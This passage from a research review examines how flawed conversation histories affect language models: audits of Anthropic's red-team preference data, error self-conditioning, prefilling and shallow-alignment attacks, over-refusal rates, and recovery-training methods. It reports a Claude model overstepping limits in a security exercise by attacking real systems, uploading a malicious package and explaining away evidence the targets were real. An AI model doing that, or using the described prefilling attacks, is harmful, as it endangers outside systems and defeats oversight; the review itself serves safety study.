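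Only 11.8% of the chosen replies were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm and gave advice. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the question, repeated it, or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers call this an "illusion of choice" because the label "chosen" suggests a good answer even when the worker had none to choose from.

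In one of their examples with a flawed history, a user asks how to pay someone under the table and then explains that they mean an undocumented worker. The assistant says it can't talk the user out of illegal activities but can help with them, and the user accepts. The preferred reply then recommends buying a slave on the dark web, and a crowdworker judged the other reply to be worse.

These figures also imply that at least 43.7% of the replies kept in the histories were harmful, if the sample is representative, because whenever the less harmful reply of a pair was harmful, the one kept was too. The true share must be much higher, because when workers preferred a useless reply, the one they rejected, which stayed in the conversation, was often toxic.

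The audit supports the claim that good examples were scarce. If the 11.8% rate holds across the whole set, the model could learn from a good refusal or explanation in about 5,000 comparisons. The researchers did not break their labels down by turn, though someone with the labels could do so in an afternoon. Acceptable replies should be much more common at the first turn than later if flawed histories caused the scarcity, but rare at every turn if the model was simply bad at refusing.

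Deciding what is harmful also involves judgement. The auditors labelled most conversations only once. When they relabelled 400 of them, the totals barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The overall shares are therefore more reliable than any single label.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older language models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They fine-tuned each on the preferred replies before applying DPO, once with only the helpfulness data and once with the full dataset. They tested the results on XSTest, which includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that an overly cautious model might refuse.

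| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.08% | 61% | 0.10% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 0.08% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98% | 63% | 0.13% | 26% |

The red-team data clearly changed how the models answered, though not always by making them refuse. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the fully trained GPT-2 model's outputs, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on helpfulness data alone, and some of those apologies were for not understanding the question. The auditors suspect that the model learned this from the many failed replies that workers preferred. Their refusal count relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may include some replies that expressed only confusion.

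XSTest measures the model's answer to an opening message, so these results concern first replies. The full dataset also includes first-turn comparisons, which could have produced the whole change by themselves, so the results don't show that training on flawed histories taught the models to avoid harm at the start of a conversation.

The auditors also found a reason for exaggerated refusals that has little to do with conversation histories. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, and a model may learn to treat the words themselves as signs of danger. The fully trained GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those containing the word "older". When the researchers removed every sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%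 for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose by about a point for Pythia. The remaining data was collected under the same rule, which suggests that the topics of the prompts contributed to the drop. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, so weaker safety training may explain part of it.

### Release and reuse

Anthropic released 38,961 attack transcripts in August 2022. Ganguli and colleagues thought the benefit to other researchers outweighed the risk that someone would use the transcripts to train a harmful model, partly because few could afford to repeat the work. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. The accompanying datasheet warns of offensive and upsetting content, restricts the transcripts to research and to building classifiers that detect harm, and says that nobody should use them to train models that produce more harmful replies.

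A careless developer could do that by accident. The assistant's replies in these transcripts are the ones workers picked as the worse of two, so a model that imitated every assistant turn would learn from the rejected replies. Imitating only the preferred replies is safer but still risky because, by the audit's figures, 43.7% of the preferred red-team replies are harmful. Red-team data makes up about 27% of all the comparisons, so nearly 12% of the replies a model would imitate in the fine-tuning stage before DPO would be harmful, even if every helpfulness reply were harmless.

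Other pipelines use different data for imitation. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example*, a guide for users of the company's training service, first fine-tunes a model on answers written by people, then trains a preference model on Anthropic's comparisons. The preference model learns from the harmful replies which of two answers people favoured, but the policy is not trained to imitate them.

By the time of the audit, more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset's original paper, and developers had used the data to train more than 200 models. Later work adopted the data more readily than the explanation Bai and colleagues gave for their overcautious assistants. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They say researchers treat this trade-off as an unavoidable consequence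 of safety, when some of it may come from the data and the way workers chose between replies.

### The trained models under attack

Ganguli and colleagues also had the red team attack the models that Anthropic had trained with this data. Each model wrote its own side of the conversation, so a harmful turn in the history was the model's own mistake. Workers still saw two replies and kept the more harmful one, so the test was harder than ordinary use.

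The researchers gave each assistant reply a harmlessness score based on everything before it and recorded the lowest score in the conversation. One harmful reply therefore gives the whole conversation a low score, even if later replies are harmless. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, and at 52 billion parameters they did as well as models with rejection sampling. Models with no safety training beyond a prompt showed no such trend. By the workers' own ratings, rejection sampling was the hardest defence to break, but the researchers thought it often worked by producing evasive replies.

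The reply with the lowest score may not be the worst one, because final-turn comparisons don't determine how scores from different conversation histories compare. The lowest scores did tend to go with attacks that workers rated as successful, but the match was far from perfect.

Training reduced harm over whole conversations in which the models wrote their own earlier replies. The training data contained both opening messages and flawed histories, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. Some of it probably came from better first replies, and some from better replies after a bad one.

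The paper prints two conversations with low scores that suggest a conversation can be harmful even when its last reply is not. In one, a model with rejection sampling answers a harmful question and begins to back away only as the requests get worse. In the other, an RLHF model keeps helping, inventing some of its information, before it finally refuses. A developer who checked only the last reply of the second conversation would have seen a refusal and counted it as a success. The researchers chose these conversations as examples of failure, so they don't show how common the pattern was.

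## How models behave when their own history contains errors

In the invented two-turn example, a harmful second reply was much more likely after a harmful first reply than after a safe one. Real conversations would probably show some gap like this even if the first reply had no influence on the second, because a hostile user or a hard question can make both replies harmful. But avoidance training can improve later replies only if a safe first reply makes the second one safer. To test whether it does, researchers insert mistakes into a model's history and compare what it does next with what it does after a clean history.

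### A running sum with planted mistakes

The clearest experiment of this kind uses a harmless task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the user supplies one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

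The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, it completes *t* turns without a mistake with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, so at a constant 99% accuracy that probability would stay above one half for 68 turns. But accuracy fell as the conversation went on. An early mistake carried forward doesn't explain the decline, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

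Long conversations may be harder for models regardless of content. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length, and because all the histories are equally long, any further drop must come from the planted errors.

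Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the researchers planted errors in a larger share of the history. They call this further drop *self-conditioning*.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the history grew longer. After an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they too lost accuracy as the planted errors increased, and self-conditioning was, if anything, stronger in larger models. This may be partly because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose. The researchers suggest that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and that a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, a pattern that larger models are better at picking up.

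Qwen3's thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason in writing before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Neither larger size nor prompting ordinary models to work step by step achieved this. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more likely to try to get the task right than to continue the pattern of the text. The thinking models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work out each turn more independently. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models never referred back to their earlier answers.

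Two remedies that need no training were also tested. Telling models to recheck the previous total before each new step helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled up their context, so accuracy later collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns a Gemma3 model had in its context, the longer it kept going, but old turns can be deleted in this task only because each step requires just the latest total.

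Earlier errors may also lead to later ones in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that such compounding errors contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household game. These figures are rough because it is often debatable whether a particular step was a mistake.

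### Drafts the model has already rejected

The model in the running-sum task isn't told that its history is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing this would help. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, first with nothing else in the prompt and then with one or two failed solutions, which the model had to check before writing its own. The failed solutions were real attempts by strong open models, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved some of the time.

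| Model | Maths contest (HMMT 2025), no draft | Maths contest, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 77% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 78% | 43% |

The contest figures come from 21 problems with 16 attempts at each, so small differences mean little. The puzzle figures come from 653 problems. A second wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the puzzles to 25%.

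In the Game of 24, models that had seen a wrong draft gave answers measurably closer to that draft than the answers they gave without one. A player in this game combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, and the distance between two answers is the number of edits that turn one tree into the other. Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the draft tries 7 × 3 + 5 − 1, which makes 25. A model that stays close to the draft might change a sign and get 27, while a solution such as (7 − 3) × (5 + 1) has a tree with a different shape.

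Warnings weren't enough. When the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and told the model not to copy its answer, accuracy still dropped on every benchmark except one that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The researchers then picked out the attempts in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Even these answers generally stayed closer to the draft's structure, although the cost in accuracy varied. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B got between 16% and 43% of these attempts right on four sets of contest problems, compared with 40% to 59% when it had no draft. (The comparison is loose, because picking out these attempts changes the mix of problems.)

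So a model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking eliminated self-conditioning, since all 11 of these models reason before answering. The difference may be due to what was in the context. A model can pass over a wrong total because it is a single number, but a draft contains a whole line of argument, and these models were instructed to read it closely.

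The drafts were also part of the prompt, not earlier assistant turns, so they aren't strictly a flawed history. In another test, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own last answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead answered several times independently and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose.

Cheng and colleagues had partial success with two remedies. Having GPT-OSS-20B rewrite the draft before using it raised its score on the HMMT 2025 problems from 21% to 62%, slightly above its score with no draft. On graduate-level science questions, rewriting raised its score only from 17% to 33%, compared with 47% with no draft. They also fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples in which it rejects a wrong draft and starts again, mixed with 40,000 in which it accepts a correct one. That raised its score after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on one contest, but only from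 18.8% to 20.7% on the next year's. The fine-tuned model also became worse at using correct drafts.

### Mistakes by the user and by the assistant

A model might go along with a wrong answer because it is deferring to the user rather than continuing its own earlier behaviour. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer when asking the question. In the other, the history shows the assistant giving a wrong answer one or more times without the user objecting, and the user then repeats the question.

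Whether the user's mistakes or the assistant's own had more effect depended on the task. On programming problems, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 45% after one wrong suggestion from the user and 36% after five mistaken assistant turns. On spatial reasoning, the losses were 39% and 37%. On controversial questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff, the models switched to the opposite view in 28% of answers when the history attributed that view to the assistant and 18% when the user expressed it. Deference to users therefore can't fully explain these effects.

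Across three small open models and six multiple-choice tests, accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one mistaken assistant turn and by 24 to 62% after five. How reliably a model solved a question beforehand was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the mistake.

The researchers also checked which wrong answers the models chose on a set of difficult science questions with four options. They picked the planted mistake at random from the three wrong options, so a model guessing among those three would match it a third of the time. After two mistaken turns, the planted mistake made up 45% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on which of the seven open models was tested. After ten, it made up more than 75% for every model and at least 98% for the two Gemma models. After one wrong suggestion from the user, the share ranged from 35%, hardly more than chance, to 89%.

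Correct answers in the history had a comparable effect. When Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a working but unusual program as its own earlier answer, repeated over five turns, it gave the same program in all 50 attempts on three of five problems. The model tends to repeat the answers in its history, right or wrong, which suggests that a run of good turns might protect the rest of a conversation.

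As a remedy, the researchers put synthetic mistakes into the training prompts for both reinforcement learning and DPO. The DPO version closely resembles training on final-turn preferences with flawed histories. A small Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 62% accuracy on social reasoning tests after three planted mistakes, compared with 44% for ordinary DPO. The gain on logical reasoning was about one point, and Qwen3-4B, which was already good at those questions, gained nothing.

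The training also didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several real attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that planted mistakes are often on questions the model could have answered, so it only has to ignore them to recover. Ignoring the history isn't enough when the mistakes are the model's own, because those tend to be on questions it can't answer.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

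Wang and colleagues, who study planted assistant turns, cite work showing that attackers can exploit this tendency to continue a planted start in many current models, so it isn't confined to arithmetic. But the effect may not be the same size for harmful advice as in these experiments. A wrong total looks like any other number, whereas safety training teaches models to reject advice such as mixing bleach with ammonia. That training could counteract the tendency, although Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that recognising a mistake doesn't always undo its influence.

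The remedies carry over less well to the mould conversation. In the running-sum task, a model does better when most of its old answers are removed from its context, and Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to reject a draft and start again. Starting again would be dangerous here. A model given only the message about stinging eyes might suggest rinsing them with water, because nothing in its context would show that the user is standing over a bucket of toxic gas. The model has to treat its earlier bad advice as a fact about the user's situation and also avoid giving more advice like it. None of the experiments above tests whether models can do both.

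### Claude models in conversations that began badly

Anthropic's post on users' wellbeing describes a test in which newer Claude models continued real conversations from partway through. The conversations were about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, and users had shared them as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the conversation badly. The table compares the share of appropriate responses in this test with the results of two ordinary tests.

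| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Real conversations begun by older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Each column uses different conversations, so the fall from 97.2% to 36% doesn't measure the effect of a bad history on Opus 4.1. Comparing the models within a column is safer. The models are within two points of each other on single messages and 55 points apart on conversations that older models began, so a test of first replies would have shown almost nothing about how well they recover from a bad history.

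A model can apparently become good at avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, while remaining poor at recovering from it. In long conversations where the models wrote all the assistant turns themselves, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when they took over older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes to a degree that users might find excessive, and says it had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

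A later release also suggests that overall alignment and resistance to prefilling don't improve together. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling, the practice of putting words into the assistant's side of a conversation.

### Resuming a hacking exercise midway

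The most serious consequences came from histories that the models had produced themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

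Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript close to its harmful actions. It never stopped immediately when they left the transcript unchanged. When they ended the transcript with a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, and to 40% when three did. They call this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two other incidents.

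Part of the drop may come from distance alone, since any instruction could have less effect as more text follows it. A version with three harmless turns after the reminder would separate the effect of distance from that of the harmful turns. The error-free histories served the same purpose in the running-sum task.

The history also seems to have affected how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. The copies were asked directly, which could account for some of the gap. But the researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after it decided to upload the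 package, and in only around 15% a few hundred actions later. The model's explicit reasoning did not correct this, because the model used it to explain the evidence away.

In another incident, an internal research model broke into a company's systems, recognised the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised the rate to 100%. A single transcript in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to recover.

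### Planted turns and the model's own

Most of these tests rely on a model treating words it didn't write as its own. Anthropic says its continued conversations are hard because the model tries to stay consistent with what it takes to be its earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models don't always take planted turns for their own. They had models continue transcripts in which the assistant had already begun seriously harmful actions, then asked whether the earlier turns were the model's own work. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of these transcripts.

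Opus 4.5 might have disowned the harmful insertions because they were harmful, regardless of who wrote them, and the researchers had no genuine harmful transcripts by Opus 4.5 to compare them with. So they also inserted harmless preferences, for example by making the assistant favour blockbuster games when the model consistently chose indie ones. Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned its own text. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the turn as foreign. In other cases, it identified the insertion but still went along with it.

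Such answers aren't always reliable. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most of its own successful work as not its own. Some of the apparent detection came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages, and removing them substantially changed the results.

A model that behaves well after a planted harmful turn may be rejecting words it didn't write, and it might do worse after a mistake of its own. The same doubt applies to training on stored conversations, where another model usually wrote the flawed turns. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring whether a model detects planted text separately from whether it resists it. Re-running a model's own transcripts, as Anthropic did after the security incidents, largely avoids the problem, but a developer can do this only after the model has gone wrong.

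## Training models to recover after something unsafe was said

If unsafe turns earlier in a conversation make a model's next reply worse, an obvious remedy is to train the model on conversations where a good reply follows unsafe turns. Researchers at Facebook tried this with chatbots in 2021, when people usually worried about chatbots making offensive remarks rather than giving detailed help with something dangerous.

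### Apologising when someone objects

For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) started with conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad chatbots into offensive remarks. They took 7,049 four-message excerpts, each ending in an unsafe message from either the bot or the human. A new group of workers wrote objections to these messages, and another group answered the objections politely, trying to steer the conversation somewhere friendlier. After more workers checked the results, the dataset had 7,881 dialogues, each with an unsafe remark, an objection and a gracious reply.

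The researchers fine-tuned two chatbots on these dialogues, mixed in equal parts with ordinary chat. The larger bot, with 2.7 billion parameters, apologised in 19% of its replies to objections before fine-tuning and in about 90% afterwards. When raters judged which reply would lead to a more civil conversation, they chose the fine-tuned bot over the original 83% of the time and had no significant preference between it and the human-written replies.

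A bot that learns to apologise may do it constantly, so the researchers counted how often it said "sorry". The word appeared in 98% of replies to objections but only 6% of replies in ordinary chat, compared with 5% before training. Spot checks found that most of the uses in ordinary chat expressed sympathy. In a trial version, the training data included descriptions of the speakers for ordinary chats but not for objection dialogues, which gave the bot a false cue for when to apologise. That version said "sorry" in 25% of ordinary replies, and only 40% of those uses made sense. The final version still apologised when a user called the historical ban on women voting sexist.

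Ung and colleagues did not try to make the bots' own remarks safer, and they barely measured whether those remarks became safer. An automatic classifier rated 97.9% of the retrained bot's replies in ordinary chat as safe, compared with 98.1% before retraining. But ordinary chat contains few provocations, so this doesn't show how often either bot would say something offensive when provoked. The researchers expected no improvement there, writing that the model would keep making the kind of remark it had just promised to reflect on. In one sample conversation, the bot agrees that a goldfish would make good food and, when the user objects, promises never to say anything like that again.

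Recovery in this dataset always follows an objection, so the bot never has to notice for itself that something was wrong. A user who reports only that their eyes are stinging gives less of a hint, and one who makes a second bucket of the same mixture without concern gives none.

### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Much of the later work shifted to recovery within a single reply, training the model to stop and turn back after it begins to write something harmful. This differs from recovering after an earlier harmful turn, which the user has already read and may have acted on. The training problem is similar, though, because in both cases the model has to continue well from unsafe text.

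This work started from a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called *shallow safety alignment*. They compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request. Making Llama-2-7B without safety training start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 69% to 2%. The safety-trained version complied with almost no harmful requests by itself, but it complied with 42% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and with 57% after forty.

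Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case. Write *x* for the request, *h*<sub>1</sub> for the first token of a harmful reply and *h*<sub>>1</sub> for the rest. The probability of the whole reply is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, the model shows perfect avoidance and no recovery, because it never gives the harmful reply unprompted but always completes one that someone else has begun.

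Ordinary safety training rarely covers recovery from a harmful opening. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. Training therefore rarely penalizes what the model would do after one.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on refusals to 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came partway through a harmful reply, after the first 1 to 100 tokens. After this training, a forty-token harmful opening succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57%.

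Attacks that let the model write the opening of its own response also became less effective. One of them, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and its success rate on one test fell from 66% to 19%. The recovery examples, with their harmful openings, may not have caused this drop, because half the training examples were ordinary refusals and the comparison was with the model before any of this extra training.

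Shallow alignment persists, and *ShallowDefend* (2026), a method for defending models in multi-turn conversations, treats it as a known property of current models. The method still intervenes early in the reply, but it replaces the refusal phrase with a written assessment and an explicit decision that controls the rest of the reply.

### Restarting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models have more room to recover because they write out their thinking first and can change course before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such models with a method called RECAP. For half the harmful requests, they began the model's reasoning with 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model and rewarded a safe final answer. For half the harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, they began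 it with reasoning that leaned towards refusal, so the model also practised overcoming needless refusals.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the share of safe answers after planted unsafe reasoning to 99%, compared with 79% for the same reinforcement learning without planted text. It also raised the share of safe answers from 73% to 89% on WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise their harmful purpose, even though that test contained no planted text.

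RECAP uses the same stored openings throughout training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such openings cover only a small part of what can go wrong and differ from the model's own errors (covariate shift). Their method instead collects openings from the model as it trains.

The model first answers a request from scratch. A second model, the guard, then reads the reasoning and labels each token according to whether the text up to that point is safe. If two tokens in a row get a label other than safe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the request with everything up to the cut. The store holds 256 of these openings, and new ones replace the oldest, so they roughly reflect the model's current mistakes.

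At each later step, training draws on stored openings first and goes back to fresh requests only when the store is empty. From each opening, the model writes 16 continuations, each with an answer. For a harmful request, a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. For a harmless request, the answer must be safe and must also not be a refusal. The training algorithm, DAPO, then compares each reward with the others in its group:

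$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 continuations recover, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each recovery gets an advantage of about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. The stored opening serves only as context, as with a masked history, so training doesn't directly change how likely the model is to write it. Continuations of stored openings never go back into the store.

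The method depends on how well the guard detects unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 partial reasoning texts, with GPT-4o as the judge. About 94% of the texts it flagged were unsafe, but the paper's error counts imply that it missed roughly a third of the unsafe ones.

The researchers trained three open reasoning models on 3,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. One was Qwen3-8B. The other two, based on Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion), had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table compares Self-ReSET with RECAP and with plain reinforcement learning (DAPO without stored openings). HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, WildJailbreak and Fortress contain adversarial ones, and the harmless requests again come from XSTest.

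| Model and training | HarmBench, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | Fortress, safe | XSTest, answered | AIME 2024 maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, untrained | 23.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% | 51.9% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% | 50.2% |
| RECAP | 86.9% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 94.0% | 52.1% |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1% | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, untrained | 30.1% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 96.4% | 44.4% |
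| Plain reinforcement learning | 97.3% | 87.8% | 74.2% | 91.2% | 46.5% |
| RECAP | 97.8% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 98.4% | 94.6% | 87.7% | 98.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 63.3% | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 89.0% | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| RECAP | 84.7% | 80.2% | 62.5% | 96.2% | 62.1% |
| Self-ReSET | 98.1% | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

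Self-ReSET's gains are largest on adversarial requests. On direct requests, plain reinforcement learning did about as well for two of the three models. Two other baselines, STAR-1 and SafeChain, fine-tuned the models on examples of safe reasoning. STAR-1 had the best HarmBench score for two of the three models, but it made the models refuse between 12% and 26% of harmless requests. Models trained with Self-ReSET refused at most 4%, and their mathematical ability stayed about the same.

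The comparison with RECAP needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented RECAP because its code wasn't available. Their version did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues had found a ten-point gain on WildJailbreak with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

Results from the smallest model, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, may help explain why Self-ReSET did better. This model wrote RECAP's unsafe openings before it was trained to recover, so they were its own text when training began. RECAP still reached only 75% on WildJailbreak, compared with 91% for Self-ReSET. So it isn't enough for the model to have written the openings at some point, perhaps because they go out of date as the model changes. Self-ReSET also cuts the reasoning off where it first turns unsafe, and the model may recover more easily from there than after 500 words of unsafe reasoning. The experiment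 doesn't separate these explanations.

Recovery was still far from complete after longer stretches of unsafe reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers planted unsafe reasoning of various lengths. The Self-ReSET version of DeepSeek-Qwen-7B gave a safe answer 75% of the time after 50 tokens, but only 40% after a full piece of unsafe reasoning. Qwen3-8B did much better, at 88% and 81%. On a set of attacks that gradually work harmful intent into harmless-looking reasoning, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 24% and 37% of the time, although no other method got above 11%.

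### Did the models go wrong less often?

All these scores depend on the final answer. A model can improve them by entering unsafe reasoning less often from a clean start, which is avoidance, or by getting out of it more often, which is recovery. If a share *e* of replies pass into unsafe reasoning and the model recovers from a share ρ of those, then

$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) \approx e\,(1-\rho)$$

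leaving aside safe reasoning that somehow ends in an unsafe answer. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 17.2% of the time after plain reinforcement learning and 4.9% after Self-ReSET. Suppose half its replies entered unsafe reasoning in both cases. The recovery rate would then have risen from 66% to 90%. But if the recovery rate had stayed at 66%, the same result would require the entry rate to fall from 50% to 14%.

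Zhang and colleagues report the recovery rate, which was much higher for Self-ReSET than for the other reinforcement learning methods on both WildJailbreak and Fortress. They don't report the entry rate, *e*, although they must have had the numbers for it. To calculate how often a model recovers from unsafe reasoning, they first had to find the replies that contained it, and *e* is the number of those replies divided by the total.

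They conclude in an appendix that the method also helps models avoid unsafe reasoning in the first place, but their evidence is one pair of transcripts. Given a request for an article about a secretly recorded politician, the untrained DeepSeek-Llama model plans the piece and writes it, while the trained model objects on privacy grounds and refuses without ever moving towards complying. One pair can't show how often this happens. The comparison is also with the untrained model, so plain reinforcement learning might have produced the same refusal.

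The test with planted reasoning allows a rough estimate, because it shows how often each model fails once its reasoning has turned unsafe. Dividing the failure rate from a clean start by the failure rate after a planted opening gives an implied entry rate:

| Model and training | Unsafe answers, clean start | Unsafe answers, after 50 planted tokens | Implied entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, untrained | 51.9% | 86.3% | 60% |
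| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 68.7% | 43% |
| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 25.2% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, untrained | 51.2% | 82.1% | 62% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 47.2% | 26% |
| Self-ReSET | 5.4% | 17.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 44.0% | 92.5% | 48% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 43.4% | 40% |
| Self-ReSET | 4.9% | 12.3% | 40% |

On this estimate, plain reinforcement learning made all three models enter unsafe reasoning less often. Practising recovery added little to that reduction, except perhaps in the smallest model, and nearly all the extra safety came from better recovery. With the full-length planted reasoning instead of 50 tokens, the drop for DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is bigger, from 33% to 14%, but the other two models again change by about three points or less.

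These estimates could be some way off. The planted texts came from requests on which the reasoning had already gone wrong, and those requests are probably harder than average. The scores are also consistent with every version of a model having been tested on the same set of texts (131 of them for DeepSeek-Qwen-7B). The trained models were therefore probably continuing the untrained model's words, and they might recover more easily from their own lapses.

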